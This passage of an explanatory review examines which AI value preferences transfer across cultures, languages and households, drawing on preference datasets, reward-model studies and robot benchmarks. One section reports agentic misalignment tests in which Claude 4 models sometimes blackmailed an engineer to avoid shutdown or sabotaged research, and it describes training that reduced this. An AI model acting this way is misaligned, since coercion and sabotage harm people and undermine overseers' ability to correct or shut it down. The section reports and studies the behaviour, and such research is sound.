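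The difference matters for training. Using PRISM's prompts, the researchers had a GPT-4o judge choose whichever answer better fitted a target value, then trained models on those choices. Models trained on choices between PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, expressed the target value better than the untrained ones only about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on choices between deliberately varied answers from a single model did so about 70–90% of the time.

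Raters in two countries may choose the same answers only because the answers they would have disagreed about were not among the options. Their agreement therefore doesn't establish that the preference behind those choices is portable.

For a survey of people's preferences, the researchers therefore wrote and edited the options themselves. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in their own language. Each prompt came with four answers: one from each end of a value dimension, a balanced one and a standard one from a Llama model. In all five countries, most people's average choices were near the balanced position, but a substantial number fell in each of the four combinations of values (traditional or secular, and survival-oriented or self-expressive).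 The 21 models tested on the same prompts in English fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive combination, which contained only 41% of people's scores. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

Part of the spread within each country is probably noise. Only about seven of the 20 prompts concerned each of these two dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who clicked at random on seven prompts would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle. Such noise would scatter people in every direction, so it cannot explain why the models all fall on the same side.

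The team then had paid raters compare varied answers, and published the results as the Community Alignment dataset:

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

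The last row is the most useful for studying portability because ten or more people judged the same answers to the same prompt, so their disagreements cannot come from differences in the prompts.

### Disagreement about harm

Kirk and colleagues cite *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) among the evidence that raters' social backgrounds affect their labels, even though people might be expected to agree more about which answers are harmful than about which they like. The dataset contains over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, or nearly 1,900 per conversation. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the raters were demographically balanced, and the ratings cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy.

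If 30 out of 100 raters call an answer harmful, they may have misread it, or they may belong to a group that it insults. A majority vote would label the answer safe either way. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to distinguish sincere disagreement from disagreement caused by careless rating, badly designed questions or poor material. Asking the same people again later would help, as it does with measures of risk preference, because raters who sincerely object to an answer should usually object again.

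### From a questionnaire to a concrete case

A system that knew someone's general values might be able to work out what they would want in a new situation. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* with a dataset called Re3Culture. Local companies recruited more than 700 people, with over 150 each from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The researchers screened them for long-standing ties to the local culture and sought a mix of ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups, but did not try to match national populations exactly.

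Participants first completed a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values. They then chose topics such as family or work, wrote three to five principles for each, and picked a question from a prepared pool. One question is whether to accept useful exam notes from a classmate who expects a favour in return, if you may not be able to repay it. Participants could use a question only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for importance in their culture, for distinctiveness and for realism. They ranked the values that mattered in the case and wrote an answer based on them. They did all this twice, once for their own view and once for what they thought their community believed.

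GPT-5.4 matched the values people had named to Schwartz's ten, and the researchers checked whether each person's questionnaire put them in the same order. The questionnaire was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Questionnaires from participants with very different values were right less often, so a person's own answers contain some information. But a system that used those answers to predict whether someone would put security or freedom first in a particular case would do little better than chance.

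The test was hard. It covered only values the participant had already picked as relevant, so a questionnaire got no credit for predicting which values would come up. GPT-5.4 may also have matched some values wrongly. The pool favoured questions where values conflict, though those are also the cases where a system most needs guidance.

Priorities depended heavily on the topic. Averaged over the four cultures, conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (20.1% of the total weight against 15.3%). In questions about personal life choices, self-direction had about three times as much weight as conformity (36.1% against 11.5%). Each question came with its own list of suggested values, which participants could add to, so differences between the lists may explain some of this shift.

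The researchers also compared priorities between pairs of cases and found them most similar when both cases shared a culture and a topic. Priorities differed more when only the culture or only the topic changed. What a system learns about Korean priorities in family disputes may therefore help with another Korean family dispute, but it is a weaker guide to disputes at work.

Demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as the cultures did. On the values questionnaire, which has a six-point scale, the average gap was 0.306 points between groups in the same culture and 0.354 between cultures. Chance inflates the first figure because some groups are small. Each of the five regions in the Chinese sample, for example, has only roughly 30 or 40 people. However, random subsets of each sample resembled the whole sample more closely than the demographic groups did, so chance is unlikely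 to explain all of the difference between groups.

### What a preference label leaves out

Suppose Maria has lost her mother and asks a chatbot for comfort. One answer is secular and well written, and the other is religious and clumsy. She prefers religious comfort, which is worth 1 point to her, but good writing is worth 2, so the secular answer scores 1 point higher and she will usually choose it. When she does, the dataset records only that she preferred that answer.

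If the better-written answer is usually the secular one, a reward model could learn that people like Maria want secular comfort. This is a *confound*: two features occur together in the data, so the data cannot show which one people cared about. (The Deep Value Benchmark creates confounds like this on purpose, to see which feature a model picks up.)

To find out how often values drive real choices, Yao and colleagues reanalysed 200 PRISM participants' conversations about values and controversies. They used GPT-5.4 to search the written feedback on 775 conversations for every reason people gave for preferring some answers. Helpfulness appeared in 55.7% of the feedback, factual accuracy in 29.5%, good writing in 17.4% and agreement with the person's values in 11.4%. People did not become steadily more likely to mention values as the chosen and rejected answers differed more in values. The share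 mentioning them was 5.7% in the quarter of conversations with the smallest differences, then 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% as the differences grew.

The 11.4% figure probably understates the role of values. PRISM asked for feedback on the conversation as a whole, including what was good, bad or missing, so people may not have listed everything that influenced their choice. They may also be unaware of some influences, as the surveys of everyday norms suggest. And if nearly all the answers leaned secular and self-expressive, as Community Alignment found, people had few chances to choose by values, but this would not make the labels a better record of what people value.

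Even when people write their own answers, the same conclusion can rest on different values. Re3Culture asked whether neighbours should put pressure on residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C in a heatwave. Two Singaporeans gave almost identical answers, that it should be a personal choice. One put educating people with facts first, followed by using resources responsibly, while the other put people's freedom to choose first. They might well disagree about a public campaign to make people feel guilty about wasting electricity, and their answers about air conditioning would not predict that.

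Asking people to rank their values recovers some of the missing information. A model judge rated 95.3% of the written answers as consistent with the values the participant had listed, falling to 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values. But only 34.9% of the answers clearly showed the participant's order of priority, so a reader usually couldn't have told from the answers alone which value came first.

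### Reward models in other languages

Reward models trained in one language can work well in another, despite this variation in preferences. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve a language model's output in another. In one method, the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the best.

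The summarization experiments covered every pairing of English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They compared output produced with a reward model to the language model's output without one, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. When the reward model was used to pick the best answer, the win rate averaged 58.8% over the 30 cross-language pairs, as judged by a larger language model. In the best case, human judges preferred the output produced with the reward model more than 70% of the time. Experiments on ordinary chat in English, Spanish and Russian gave similar results.

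A reward model trained on a different language from the language model's sometimes worked better than one trained on the same language. Wu and colleagues think this is because a reward model can pick up quirks from its training data, such as giving higher scores to responses with certain words. A language model that writes in the same language can learn to exploit those quirks, but one that writes in another language rarely uses those words.

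Tasks such as summarization mostly call for judgements of quality, since a summary that misses the main point is bad in both Turkish and English. The researchers assume that a good answer remains good in translation, and they expect reward models to transfer less well when a task depends on culture. They kept the task the same when they changed the language. Gârbacea argues that people want brevity and coverage from a summary but elaboration and flair from creative writing. A reward model that transfers from English summaries to Turkish ones might therefore still rate English stories inaccurately.

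In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on cultural questions in ten languages. The models had to pick the right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 76.5%. It scored 76.0% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, compared with 92.3% on a translated test of general quality in the same languages.

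The test format alone could explain most of this drop. The general test offers only two answers at a time. A model that picks the right answer over any one wrong answer 92.3% of the time would pick it over three wrong answers about 79% of the time if the comparisons were independent, since $0.923^3 \approx 0.79$.

An experiment with 17 reward models gives a better reason to separate quality from cultural fit. Researchers used the reward models to train copies of the same language model, then tested the copies on cultural tasks. The reward models' scores on the general test explained less than 10% of the differences in the copies' results, while their scores on the cultural test explained more than 60%. A reward model that judges general quality well in many languages may therefore not be good at judging what suits a culture.

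In the cultural test, the models did consistently well on safety, while questions about values were the hardest and gave the most uneven results across cultures. The scores measure how often a model picks the answer that the test's builders marked as correct, so the safety results do not show that people in all ten cultures agree about harm. The test also allows only one correct answer per question, even about values, although the five-country survey found people with very different values in every country. Some of the apparent difficulty of the values questions may therefore come from the answer key.

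Weaker reward models also relied on superficial cues. The researchers edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Some edits changed the custom described, while others only removed the culture's name, translated the answer or rephrased it. The best models' scores changed most when the custom changed, while the weaker models' scores changed more with the name, language or wording. A model can therefore appear to have learned a local preference when its scores depend on these cues.

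Together, these results make it plausible that the preferences that travel between languages are mainly judgements of quality. PRISM's survey fits this, since participants agreed that answers should be factual and helpful but not on whether they should reflect the user's values. None of these studies directly compares judgements of quality with judgements of values. Researchers could do so by training a reward model on one country's choices in Community Alignment and testing it on another's, with separate scores for prompts where the answers differ mainly in quality and those where they differ mainly in values.

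### Paid raters and simulated ones

All these newer preference datasets use paid raters. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour, and Community Alignment's earned $28 to $90 depending on their country and education. For Re3Culture, the recruitment companies charged about $15 to $28.50 per participant-hour, including their own costs. Kirk and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' incentives may differ from those of the wider population. Raters may also be in a different situation from the people who need the answers. For example, a rater comparing answers about grief may admire an eloquent one when a grieving person may want a short one.

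Language models also do much of the labelling. In the Community Alignment research, a GPT-4o judge matched human labels 80–91% of the time on the survey's answers and 78–86% of the time on a sample from PRISM. That is accurate enough to detect large effects, such as the near-absence of traditional answers, but less reassuring for small ones, such as the three-percentage-point improvement over guessing from Re3Culture's questionnaires, where GPT-5.4 did the matching.

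Some developers also use models to simulate raters. Yao and colleagues compared simulated participants with their real ones. Telling a model which culture to represent brought its answers to the values questionnaire closer to those of the real sample, but random subsets of the real participants matched that sample much more closely. Simulated people with different demographic profiles also varied less than real groups did. In nearly every culture, the simulated answers were closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what they believed themselves, and closer to the views of people aged 18 to 44 than to those of older people. A developer who used simulated raters to find out which preferences are local would probably miss many of the differences within each country.

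## Controlled tests of what models carry over

When Maria chooses the secular answer, the label does not show whether she liked its tone or its prose. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the examples themselves. They choose which features occur together, then separate them and observe which one a model follows.

### A value and a surface feature, together and then apart

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who explain treatment options thoroughly, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has understood her preference would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned only the coincidence would keep sending her to family doctors.

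Their test creates such coincidences deliberately. Each item uses two values and two surface features. The two values come from a set of five of Schwartz's, such as tradition and security, and six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and not harming others. The surface features are matters of taste, such as whether an AI system addresses people formally. The researchers started with a longer list of these features and kept the ones that crowdworkers rated as shallow, neutral and widely applicable.

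In one item, a user is choosing between AI tools for reviewing contracts:

| | Option A | Option B | The user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm; adapts to the user | Corrects past errors; always works the same way | A |
| Test | Avoids harm; always works the same way | Corrects past errors; adapts to the user | ? |

The model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples, all with the same pairing, and then predicts the user's choice in the test. She will choose A if she cares about avoiding harm and B if she likes tools that adapt. Random guessing would pick A, the option that reflects the value, half the time.

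Nine models gave more than 100,000 answers and followed the value in 30% of them. Every model was below 50%, so the models leaned towards the surface feature rather than just being unsure which feature mattered. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and were worse in three of the five comparisons.

The rate was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. Adding examples does not help because they all have the same confound, as did the data the wheelchair collected on Ben in his old flat.

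The value itself made more difference. Models followed tradition most often, but still only 51% of the time. They followed universalism 42% of the time, and keeping promises and self-improvement least often. They tended to follow values they rated as distinctive and unpopular, though the researchers treat this finding as exploratory. A user whose choices express tradition may therefore have a better chance of being understood than one who cares about keeping promises.

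Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the overall rate only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

### When the surface feature is a reasonable guess

A model can be right to follow the surface feature. Someone buying software may well care more about whether it adapts to her than about any duty on Ross's list. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that values are harder to see in a choice than surface features and do not always guide what people choose. They also call their perfect pairing a worst case. In ordinary data, the two features would sometimes appear separately, and a model could learn from those exceptions. They therefore suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

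The result with explicit instructions partly answers this objection. Even when the models were told to go by the value, which made the surface feature the wrong guide, they followed it about two-thirds of the time.

The hard part seems to be working out which value explains the choices. People who were told which value a user preferred predicted the intended choice 91% of the time, and language models also did well at matching options to values once they knew which values were involved. But neither check required inferring the value from the examples, so these results do not show how well people would do on the main test. The models leaned towards surface features, and we do not know whether people would too.

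The models also saw the examples only in the prompt, and training a model on thousands of such choices could produce a different result. All nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025, so 30% is not an estimate for current models.

### Telling a model which value to follow

A household robot could avoid this guesswork if its owner told it which value to put first. *ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses 8,707 computer-generated household scenes to test whether this works. In one scene, a woman crouches against a hallway wall, crying, and there is water on the floor. The robot could clean the floor, which puts physical safety first, or comfort her. Scenes have about seven possible actions on average, each labelled with the value it serves.

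The researchers tested ten models that roboticists widely use, all of which take both images and text. Most are small, with two to eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and much weaker than the leading chatbots. With no instruction about values, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy and the protection of sensitive information. Language models wrote the scenes, the actions and the residents' imagined reactions, so the results show only how these models chose among these options. We would need to know what real residents want in the same scenes to call the neglect of privacy a mistake.

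How a researcher asks a question can also change which values a model appears to have. *STONIC* (2026) describes a case in which the model GLM-4.7 rated one response highest, chose a different one when it had to pick between two in reversed order, and then wrote its own answer about safety and control. This resembles Anna's inconsistency about the two bets. Models that favour safety when they pick from a list may not do so when they have to come up with an action themselves.

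Han and colleagues then told the models which value to prioritise. In some cases the value was the one behind the model's default action, and in others it conflicted with the default. In the conflicting cases the models chose wrongly about 80% of the time. That sounds like stubbornness, but picking at random would be wrong about as often:

| | Correct when the value matches the default | Correct when it conflicts |
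|---|---|---|
| Always repeating the default | 100% | 0% |
| Picking at random | about 35% | about 20% |
| Average of the ten models | 74% | 19% |

The models were not picking at random, since they did far better than 35% when the value matched their default. A model that repeated its default 60% of the time and otherwise picked at random would be correct in 74% of the matching cases, as the real models were, but in only 8% of the conflicting ones. This rough calculation suggests that the instruction had some effect, but that the models usually followed their defaults.

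The models often recognised that an action served a value, such as privacy, but still chose a different action when told to put that value first. To check whether the models could tell which action served the value, the researchers separately asked them to name the value behind an action. In the conflicting cases where a model named the value correctly, it chose the correct action only 16–29% of the time.

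Training fixed most of this, at least for similar scenes. The researchers trained one of the smallest models on 70% of the dataset and tested it on scenes it had not seen. Its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. On a different test, where the model picks a written response that fits a named value, accuracy rose only from 48% to 53.5%. The two tests differ in format and difficulty, so the gains are not strictly comparable. Still, the model seems to have learned much more about following values in household scenes like these than about following them in general.

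### Reversing a family's rules

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that puts a model in charge of a simulated robot for a week in each of several homes. Residents talk to the robot and react to what it does, and the robot can speak, search rooms, fetch things and hand them over. In one of the weeks, a family celebrates Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and the robot receives the family's rules.

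A model could pass many of these episodes without using the rules, because it has learned Korean customs from its training data. To rule this out, the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes so that, for example, the robot should serve the children before the elders. They tested seven leading models on these episodes. Of the 77 combinations of model and episode, the models passed 57 under the original rules, and they passed 56 of those 57 with the rules reversed.

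A robot that followed Korean custom would have taken the grandmother her bowl first and failed. These models followed one family's rule even though it contradicted a well-known national custom, as a robot must if people within a country differ as much as the surveys suggest. The test is small, though, and its residents are simulated. Kim and colleagues also warn that changing one family's stated rules does not show that the result generalises to other households, communities or cultures.

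The models also don't always apply the rules correctly. The best two passed 87 of the 100 episodes in the Seollal week, and GPT-4o passed 37, partly because it often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak. A judge model also assessed whether the attempted response was appropriate, even if the robot didn't carry it out. It judged GPT-4o's response appropriate in 56% of the episodes, compared with 82–92% for the other six leading models. GPT-4o is also one of the nine models in the Deep Value Benchmark, so newer models might well do better there too. But understanding a social situation is a different task from inferring a value, so these results are only a reason to rerun that benchmark with newer models.

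### A rule, a named value and an unstated value

Suppose a family tells its robot to serve the children first. The robot has to notice that dinner is starting, remember the rule and carry it out. This is *following a stated rule*, and the rule already specifies the action.

Now suppose the family says only that the children's comfort matters most. The robot has to work out what that means at this meal. It could mean serving them first, letting their soup cool or letting them leave the table early. The robot may also have to give up an action it would otherwise have chosen. This is *acting on a named value*. Even a robot that tries hard can get it wrong, like Michael, who emptied his plate in Egypt to show his appreciation.

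Finally, suppose the family says nothing, and the robot sees the children get their food first every evening. Perhaps the parents put the children's comfort above everything, or the children have an early bedtime or sit nearest the kitchen. *Inferring an unstated value* means working out which explanation is right, and the robot has to do this before it can know what to do at a restaurant or when guests come.

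The results from LUDIUS, RobotValues and the Deep Value Benchmark do not contradict one another, because each benchmark tests a different ability and a model can be good at the first and poor at the other two. In LUDIUS, the model gets a reversed rule that specifies who eats first. In RobotValues, it gets an instruction that names a value and has to find the action. In the Deep Value Benchmark, it gets only a series of choices that fit two explanations equally well.

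The three tasks probably do not explain all of the difference between the scores, because the models also differed. Apart from GPT-4o, the models tested on the reversed rules are much newer than those in the Deep Value Benchmark, and most of the ten models in RobotValues were small. A cleaner comparison would give the same model three versions of each scene: one with the rule, one with only the value, and one with only examples of what the family does. NormAd already compares the first two for etiquette.

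Models can also learn useful patterns from behaviour without understanding the reasons for them. On LUDIUS tasks that involve remembering people's routines, preferences, allergies and belongings, the best models from six developers passed 87% on average. In one situation, a resident has had a glass of wine after ten on several evenings. Late one night she says it is too early to sleep and asks whether there is anything to drink, and the robot should bring the wine. It can do this without knowing whether she drinks wine to relax or because she likes the taste. The reason starts to matter when something changes, for example when her doctor tells her to stop drinking. If she drinks to relax, herbal tea might be a good substitute.

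### Training that carries over to unlike situations

Most of the models in these tests were used as their developers had released them, but developers also need to know whether what they teach in training carries over. In *agentic misalignment* tests, a model acts on its own in a fictional company and has an incentive to do something seriously wrong. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

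Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to gaps in the safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but the good behaviour did not fully carry over to situations where the model could act. Even the AI's name made a difference, as Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

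The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a very similar temptation and resists it. Across three scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new answers to the same kind of dilemma, in which the AI also discusses its values and explains why it is resisting. Training on these reduced the rate to 3%, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

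But both kinds of example closely resemble the test, and training on them brought no improvement on a broader set of automated audits, which look for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. Yet in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with newer methods.

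Training on advice carried over better. In these examples, the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI gives thoughtful advice in a chat, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. A dataset of these examples matched the best result on the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios with 1/28 as much data, and it also improved results on the broader audits.

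The content of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, training on the advice left the rate of misbehaviour at 19%.

Training on other material that looked nothing like the tests also helped. The researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later training. Adding descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary chat exercises, along with more varied instructions, produced a small but significant improvement.

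### Why the reasons might matter

A model could learn at least two lessons from an example in which an AI refuses to blackmail someone, "act ethically" or "refuse in stories like this one". Ten thousand similar examples would not distinguish between these lessons, just as 40 choices of legal software do not distinguish avoiding harm from adapting to the user. An explanation can distinguish between them because it includes the reason for the choice. This may be why training on reasons worked better than training on actions alone.

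Step-by-step reasoning made models worse at the Deep Value Benchmark, where they had to supply their own reasons and often wrote about the surface feature. Reasoning about the wrong feature would probably strengthen the wrong lesson. In the training experiments, by contrast, the researchers shaped the reasons and had Claude check them against the constitution.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that what a model learns from examples depends partly on what it has already learned. The researchers trained models on documents about a specification of the models' intended values before the usual training on good behaviour. Models given different specifications could adopt different values even when their later training was identical.

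Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why documents work better than chats for teaching the constitution, or what the stories need to contain. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's smaller and older models, and both the scenarios and the audits cover a limited range of misbehaviour. A company also chose the values being taught. The experiments are evidence about how to make a lesson carry over, and that evidence would apply equally to a local custom that a developer mistakenly taught as a universal rule.

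Later training has not made such successes routine. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a post from an Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an assessment from people who investigate such failures, made in a post about research plans, and not a measured failure rate. It is compatible with the results on advice and stories, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and recommend the ones that worked best, and their first attempt failed in the same way.

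Lindsey also reports that recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. If so, a model's explanation will become a less reliable way to tell whether it followed a value or a surface feature. Researchers will still be able to test this by giving the model choices in which the value and the feature favor different options, but only if they have thought of the right feature.

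## Methods for separating portable values from local conventions

A robot that moves between homes could divide what it has learned into a part it keeps and a part it relearns in each new home. Researchers have proposed several ways to make this division, which differ in what they assume stays the same: a person's priorities, an average over many homes, or only the ability to learn a new community's rules.

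### Keeping priorities and relearning what matters

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, whose robot should keep away from a hot stove, hold a person's priorities fixed. They start from *features*, which are measurable aspects of a situation, such as the robot's distance from the stove, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each feature $\phi_i$, the robot learns a *calibrated feature* $\phi'_i$, which adjusts the raw value to the circumstances. In the simplest version, the reward for being in situation $s$ is a weighted sum:

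$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi'_i(\phi_i(s), s)$$

The weights $\theta_i$ are the person's priorities, and they stay the same when the circumstances change.

Suppose the robot can take a short route past the stove or a longer one that avoids it:

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the stove | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Speed | 1 | 0.4 |

The owner gives distance a weight of 2 and speed a weight of 1. When the stove is off, every distance is equally good, so the calibrated distance is 1 for both routes. The short route then scores 2 + 1 = 3 and the long one 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. When the stove is on high, the calibrated distance equals the raw distance. The short route then scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and the long one 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, so the robot takes the long route. An owner with the opposite weights would still prefer the short route with the stove on high, by 2.2 to 1.7. For that owner,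 the robot has to learn new weights but can reuse the calibration it learned for the stove.

To learn a calibrated feature, the robot shows the user two situations and asks in which one the robot respects that feature better, or whether there is no difference. "No difference" answers show the robot when a feature stops mattering. The system fits the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, using calibrated features as the scores. An ordinary preference question instead asks which situation the user likes better overall, so the answer reflects both the user's priorities and the circumstances.

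The researchers tested this with simulated users and a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The method needed up to ten times fewer preference questions than the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. With only 5 to 10 questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. All the methods had the same number of questions beforehand, so this advantage did not come from extra data. But when only one feature depended on the circumstances, the new method used all of its early questions for that feature, because the researchers assumed that users would know which one it was. Its lead was smaller when all three features depended on the circumstances. The simulated users' rewards also had exactly the form that the method assumes, and real people's rewards may not have that form.

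Twelve people then taught the system how a utensil's sharpness and the stove's heat should affect the distances it keeps. They answered 50 practice questions, then 100 questions about each feature. They rated every version trained on their answers above the uncalibrated feature. Training on 50 answers worked better than training on 25, and using 100 brought no clear further gain. The participants judged the results on a screen, so the study does not show whether they would like how a robot behaved using those results.

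Six of the 12 people described the same general pattern for how sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, and the other six described five variants of it. A robot can therefore use what it learns about knives from one owner as a reasonable first guess for the next.

A more basic objection is that context can change the preference itself. The Chinese participants in the household-robot survey wanted tact about the owner's outfit and honesty about a stranger's. The method can handle this if we say that tact matters less with strangers. The rules about plates are harder to describe this way, because leaving food is polite in an Afghan home and apparently impolite in an Indian one, and making it less important would not turn it from good to bad. A flexible calibrated feature could in principle reverse direction, but when the robot asks which situation respects a feature better,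 it assumes the user knows which direction counts as better.

### Estimating how much a rule varies between homes

A robot does not have to decide in advance which rules are local. With *partial pooling*, it estimates how much each rule varies between homes, and gives a new home's answers more weight if the rule varies a lot:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{new home's average} + (1-w) \times \text{other homes' average}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

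Here $\tau^2$ is the variance between homes, $\sigma^2$ is the variance that noise adds to a single rating, and $n$ is the number of ratings from the new home.

Suppose people in five homes rate how much they want a robot to follow two rules, on a scale from 1 to 7. Rule A is to knock before entering an occupied bathroom, and rule B is to wait in the living room between jobs. After many ratings, the five homes average 6.2, 6.4, 6.1, 6.5 and 6.3 for rule A, and 2, 6, 3, 5.5 and 4 for rule B. Someone in a sixth home then gives each rule a 2. If the noise variance is 1, the calculation is:

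| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five homes | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Variance between homes | 0.025 | 2.8 |
| Weight on the new rating | 0.025/1.025 ≈ 0.02 | 2.8/3.8 ≈ 0.74 |
| Estimate for the sixth home | about 6.2 | about 2.6 |

The robot treats the low rating for rule A as a probable slip and the low rating for rule B as a probable difference in taste. If the sixth home kept giving rule A a 2, the estimate would be halfway to 2, at 4.15, after 40 ratings.

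Five homes are too few to measure the variance precisely. If homes vary along a bell curve, the true variance for rule A could plausibly be as high as 0.21, and one rating of 2 would then lower the estimate to 5.6. The calculation also assumes that the five averages are accurate. If each were a single rating, noise would explain part of the spread, and the robot would have to subtract that part first. The estimate for rule B would then be about 2.75, and the rating of 2 would not change the estimate for rule A.

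The robot makes its worst errors when a new home is unlike the old ones. If all five homes are in Seoul, their agreement on rule A is weak evidence about Chicago, but the robot will still treat a Chicago family's complaint as a mistake. Developers can add a level to the model that groups homes by country, but they then need data from several countries to estimate how much countries differ.

Partial pooling is common outside robotics. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) argues that every method for estimating individual tastes from short purchase histories pulls the estimates towards something that customers share. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied partial pooling to differences in how 1,394 PRISM participants used the rating slider, such as how widely they spread their scores. Raj fitted a line predicting each person's ratings from a reward model's scores, then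 pulled each line towards the average one. This reduced the error in predicting new ratings by 8.58% compared with a single line for everyone, while personal lines without the pull reduced it by 7.02%. In a separate test on other data, the method made predictions worse for two of three Llama models.

Stretching or shifting someone's scale does not change which answer they score highest, so Raj's correction leaves the predicted winner of each comparison the same. The correction helps interpret a rating of 70, but it does not help identify who prefers religious comfort.

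Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in taste between people in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They gave each person $u$ a set of weights with a shared part and a personal deviation, $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$, and penalised large deviations. In artificial data with planted differences, a person's own weights predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another person's weights did. In the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, the advantage was about zero.

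In a sample of 200 Community Alignment raters, the shared part was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the starting reward model. The improvement was just as large for people whose choices were not in the training data, so the shared part is portable between these raters. Using five comparisons to learn how a new person deviates from the shared part lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, because the model fitted noise.

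The raters may still have had personal tastes. When the researchers added a strong artificial preference to PRISM, their method detected it, so the method can find such a signal with that amount of data. But they added the preference to the numerical summary of each answer that their model uses. If that summary leaves out a quality people disagree about, the method cannot detect the disagreement.

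### Choosing a value profile from the circumstances

Partial pooling measures how much homes differ but does not explain why. A system with information about the person or the situation can use it to predict the difference.

Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, does this for judgements about who should get scarce humanitarian aid. The model has eight *value profiles*, each a list of weights on the features of an option. A small network called a *gate* takes the participant's circumstances $c$, such as their country, language and assigned role, and divides a total share of 1 between the profiles. The score of option $a$ is

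$$u_a = \sum_{k=1}^{8} g_k(c)\,(x_a \cdot B_k) + \text{a small correction}$$

where $x_a$ lists the option's features, $B_k$ is the $k$-th profile and $g_k$ is its share.

A household robot could use the same design to comment on outfits. Suppose one profile gives tact a weight of 3 and honesty a weight of 1, and another reverses them. If the owner is asking, the gate might give the tactful profile a share of 0.8, so tact gets a weight of 2.6 and honesty 1.4. For a stranger, the shares are reversed, so tact gets 1.4 and honesty 2.6. If the gate has no information about who is asking and divides the shares equally, both weights are 2. The robot then averages over the hidden context, like the one that offered a handshake in every home.

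Nowak has tested the model only on a synthetic population, where it passed all 16 checks that Nowak had specified in advance. One check was whether the model could recover the hidden groups that Nowak had built into the population. It scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This shows that the method can find groups if they exist and the circumstances predict them, but not that real people's judgements have this structure. The real study will be far smaller than the simulation. Nowak plans to compare the model with a form of partial pooling.

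Facts about the situation may be better inputs to a gate than facts about the person. In the household-robot survey, nationality explained little, but a preference could reverse depending on whose outfit it was. Raj checked whether six background characteristics predicted how PRISM participants used the slider. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in one part of the correction.

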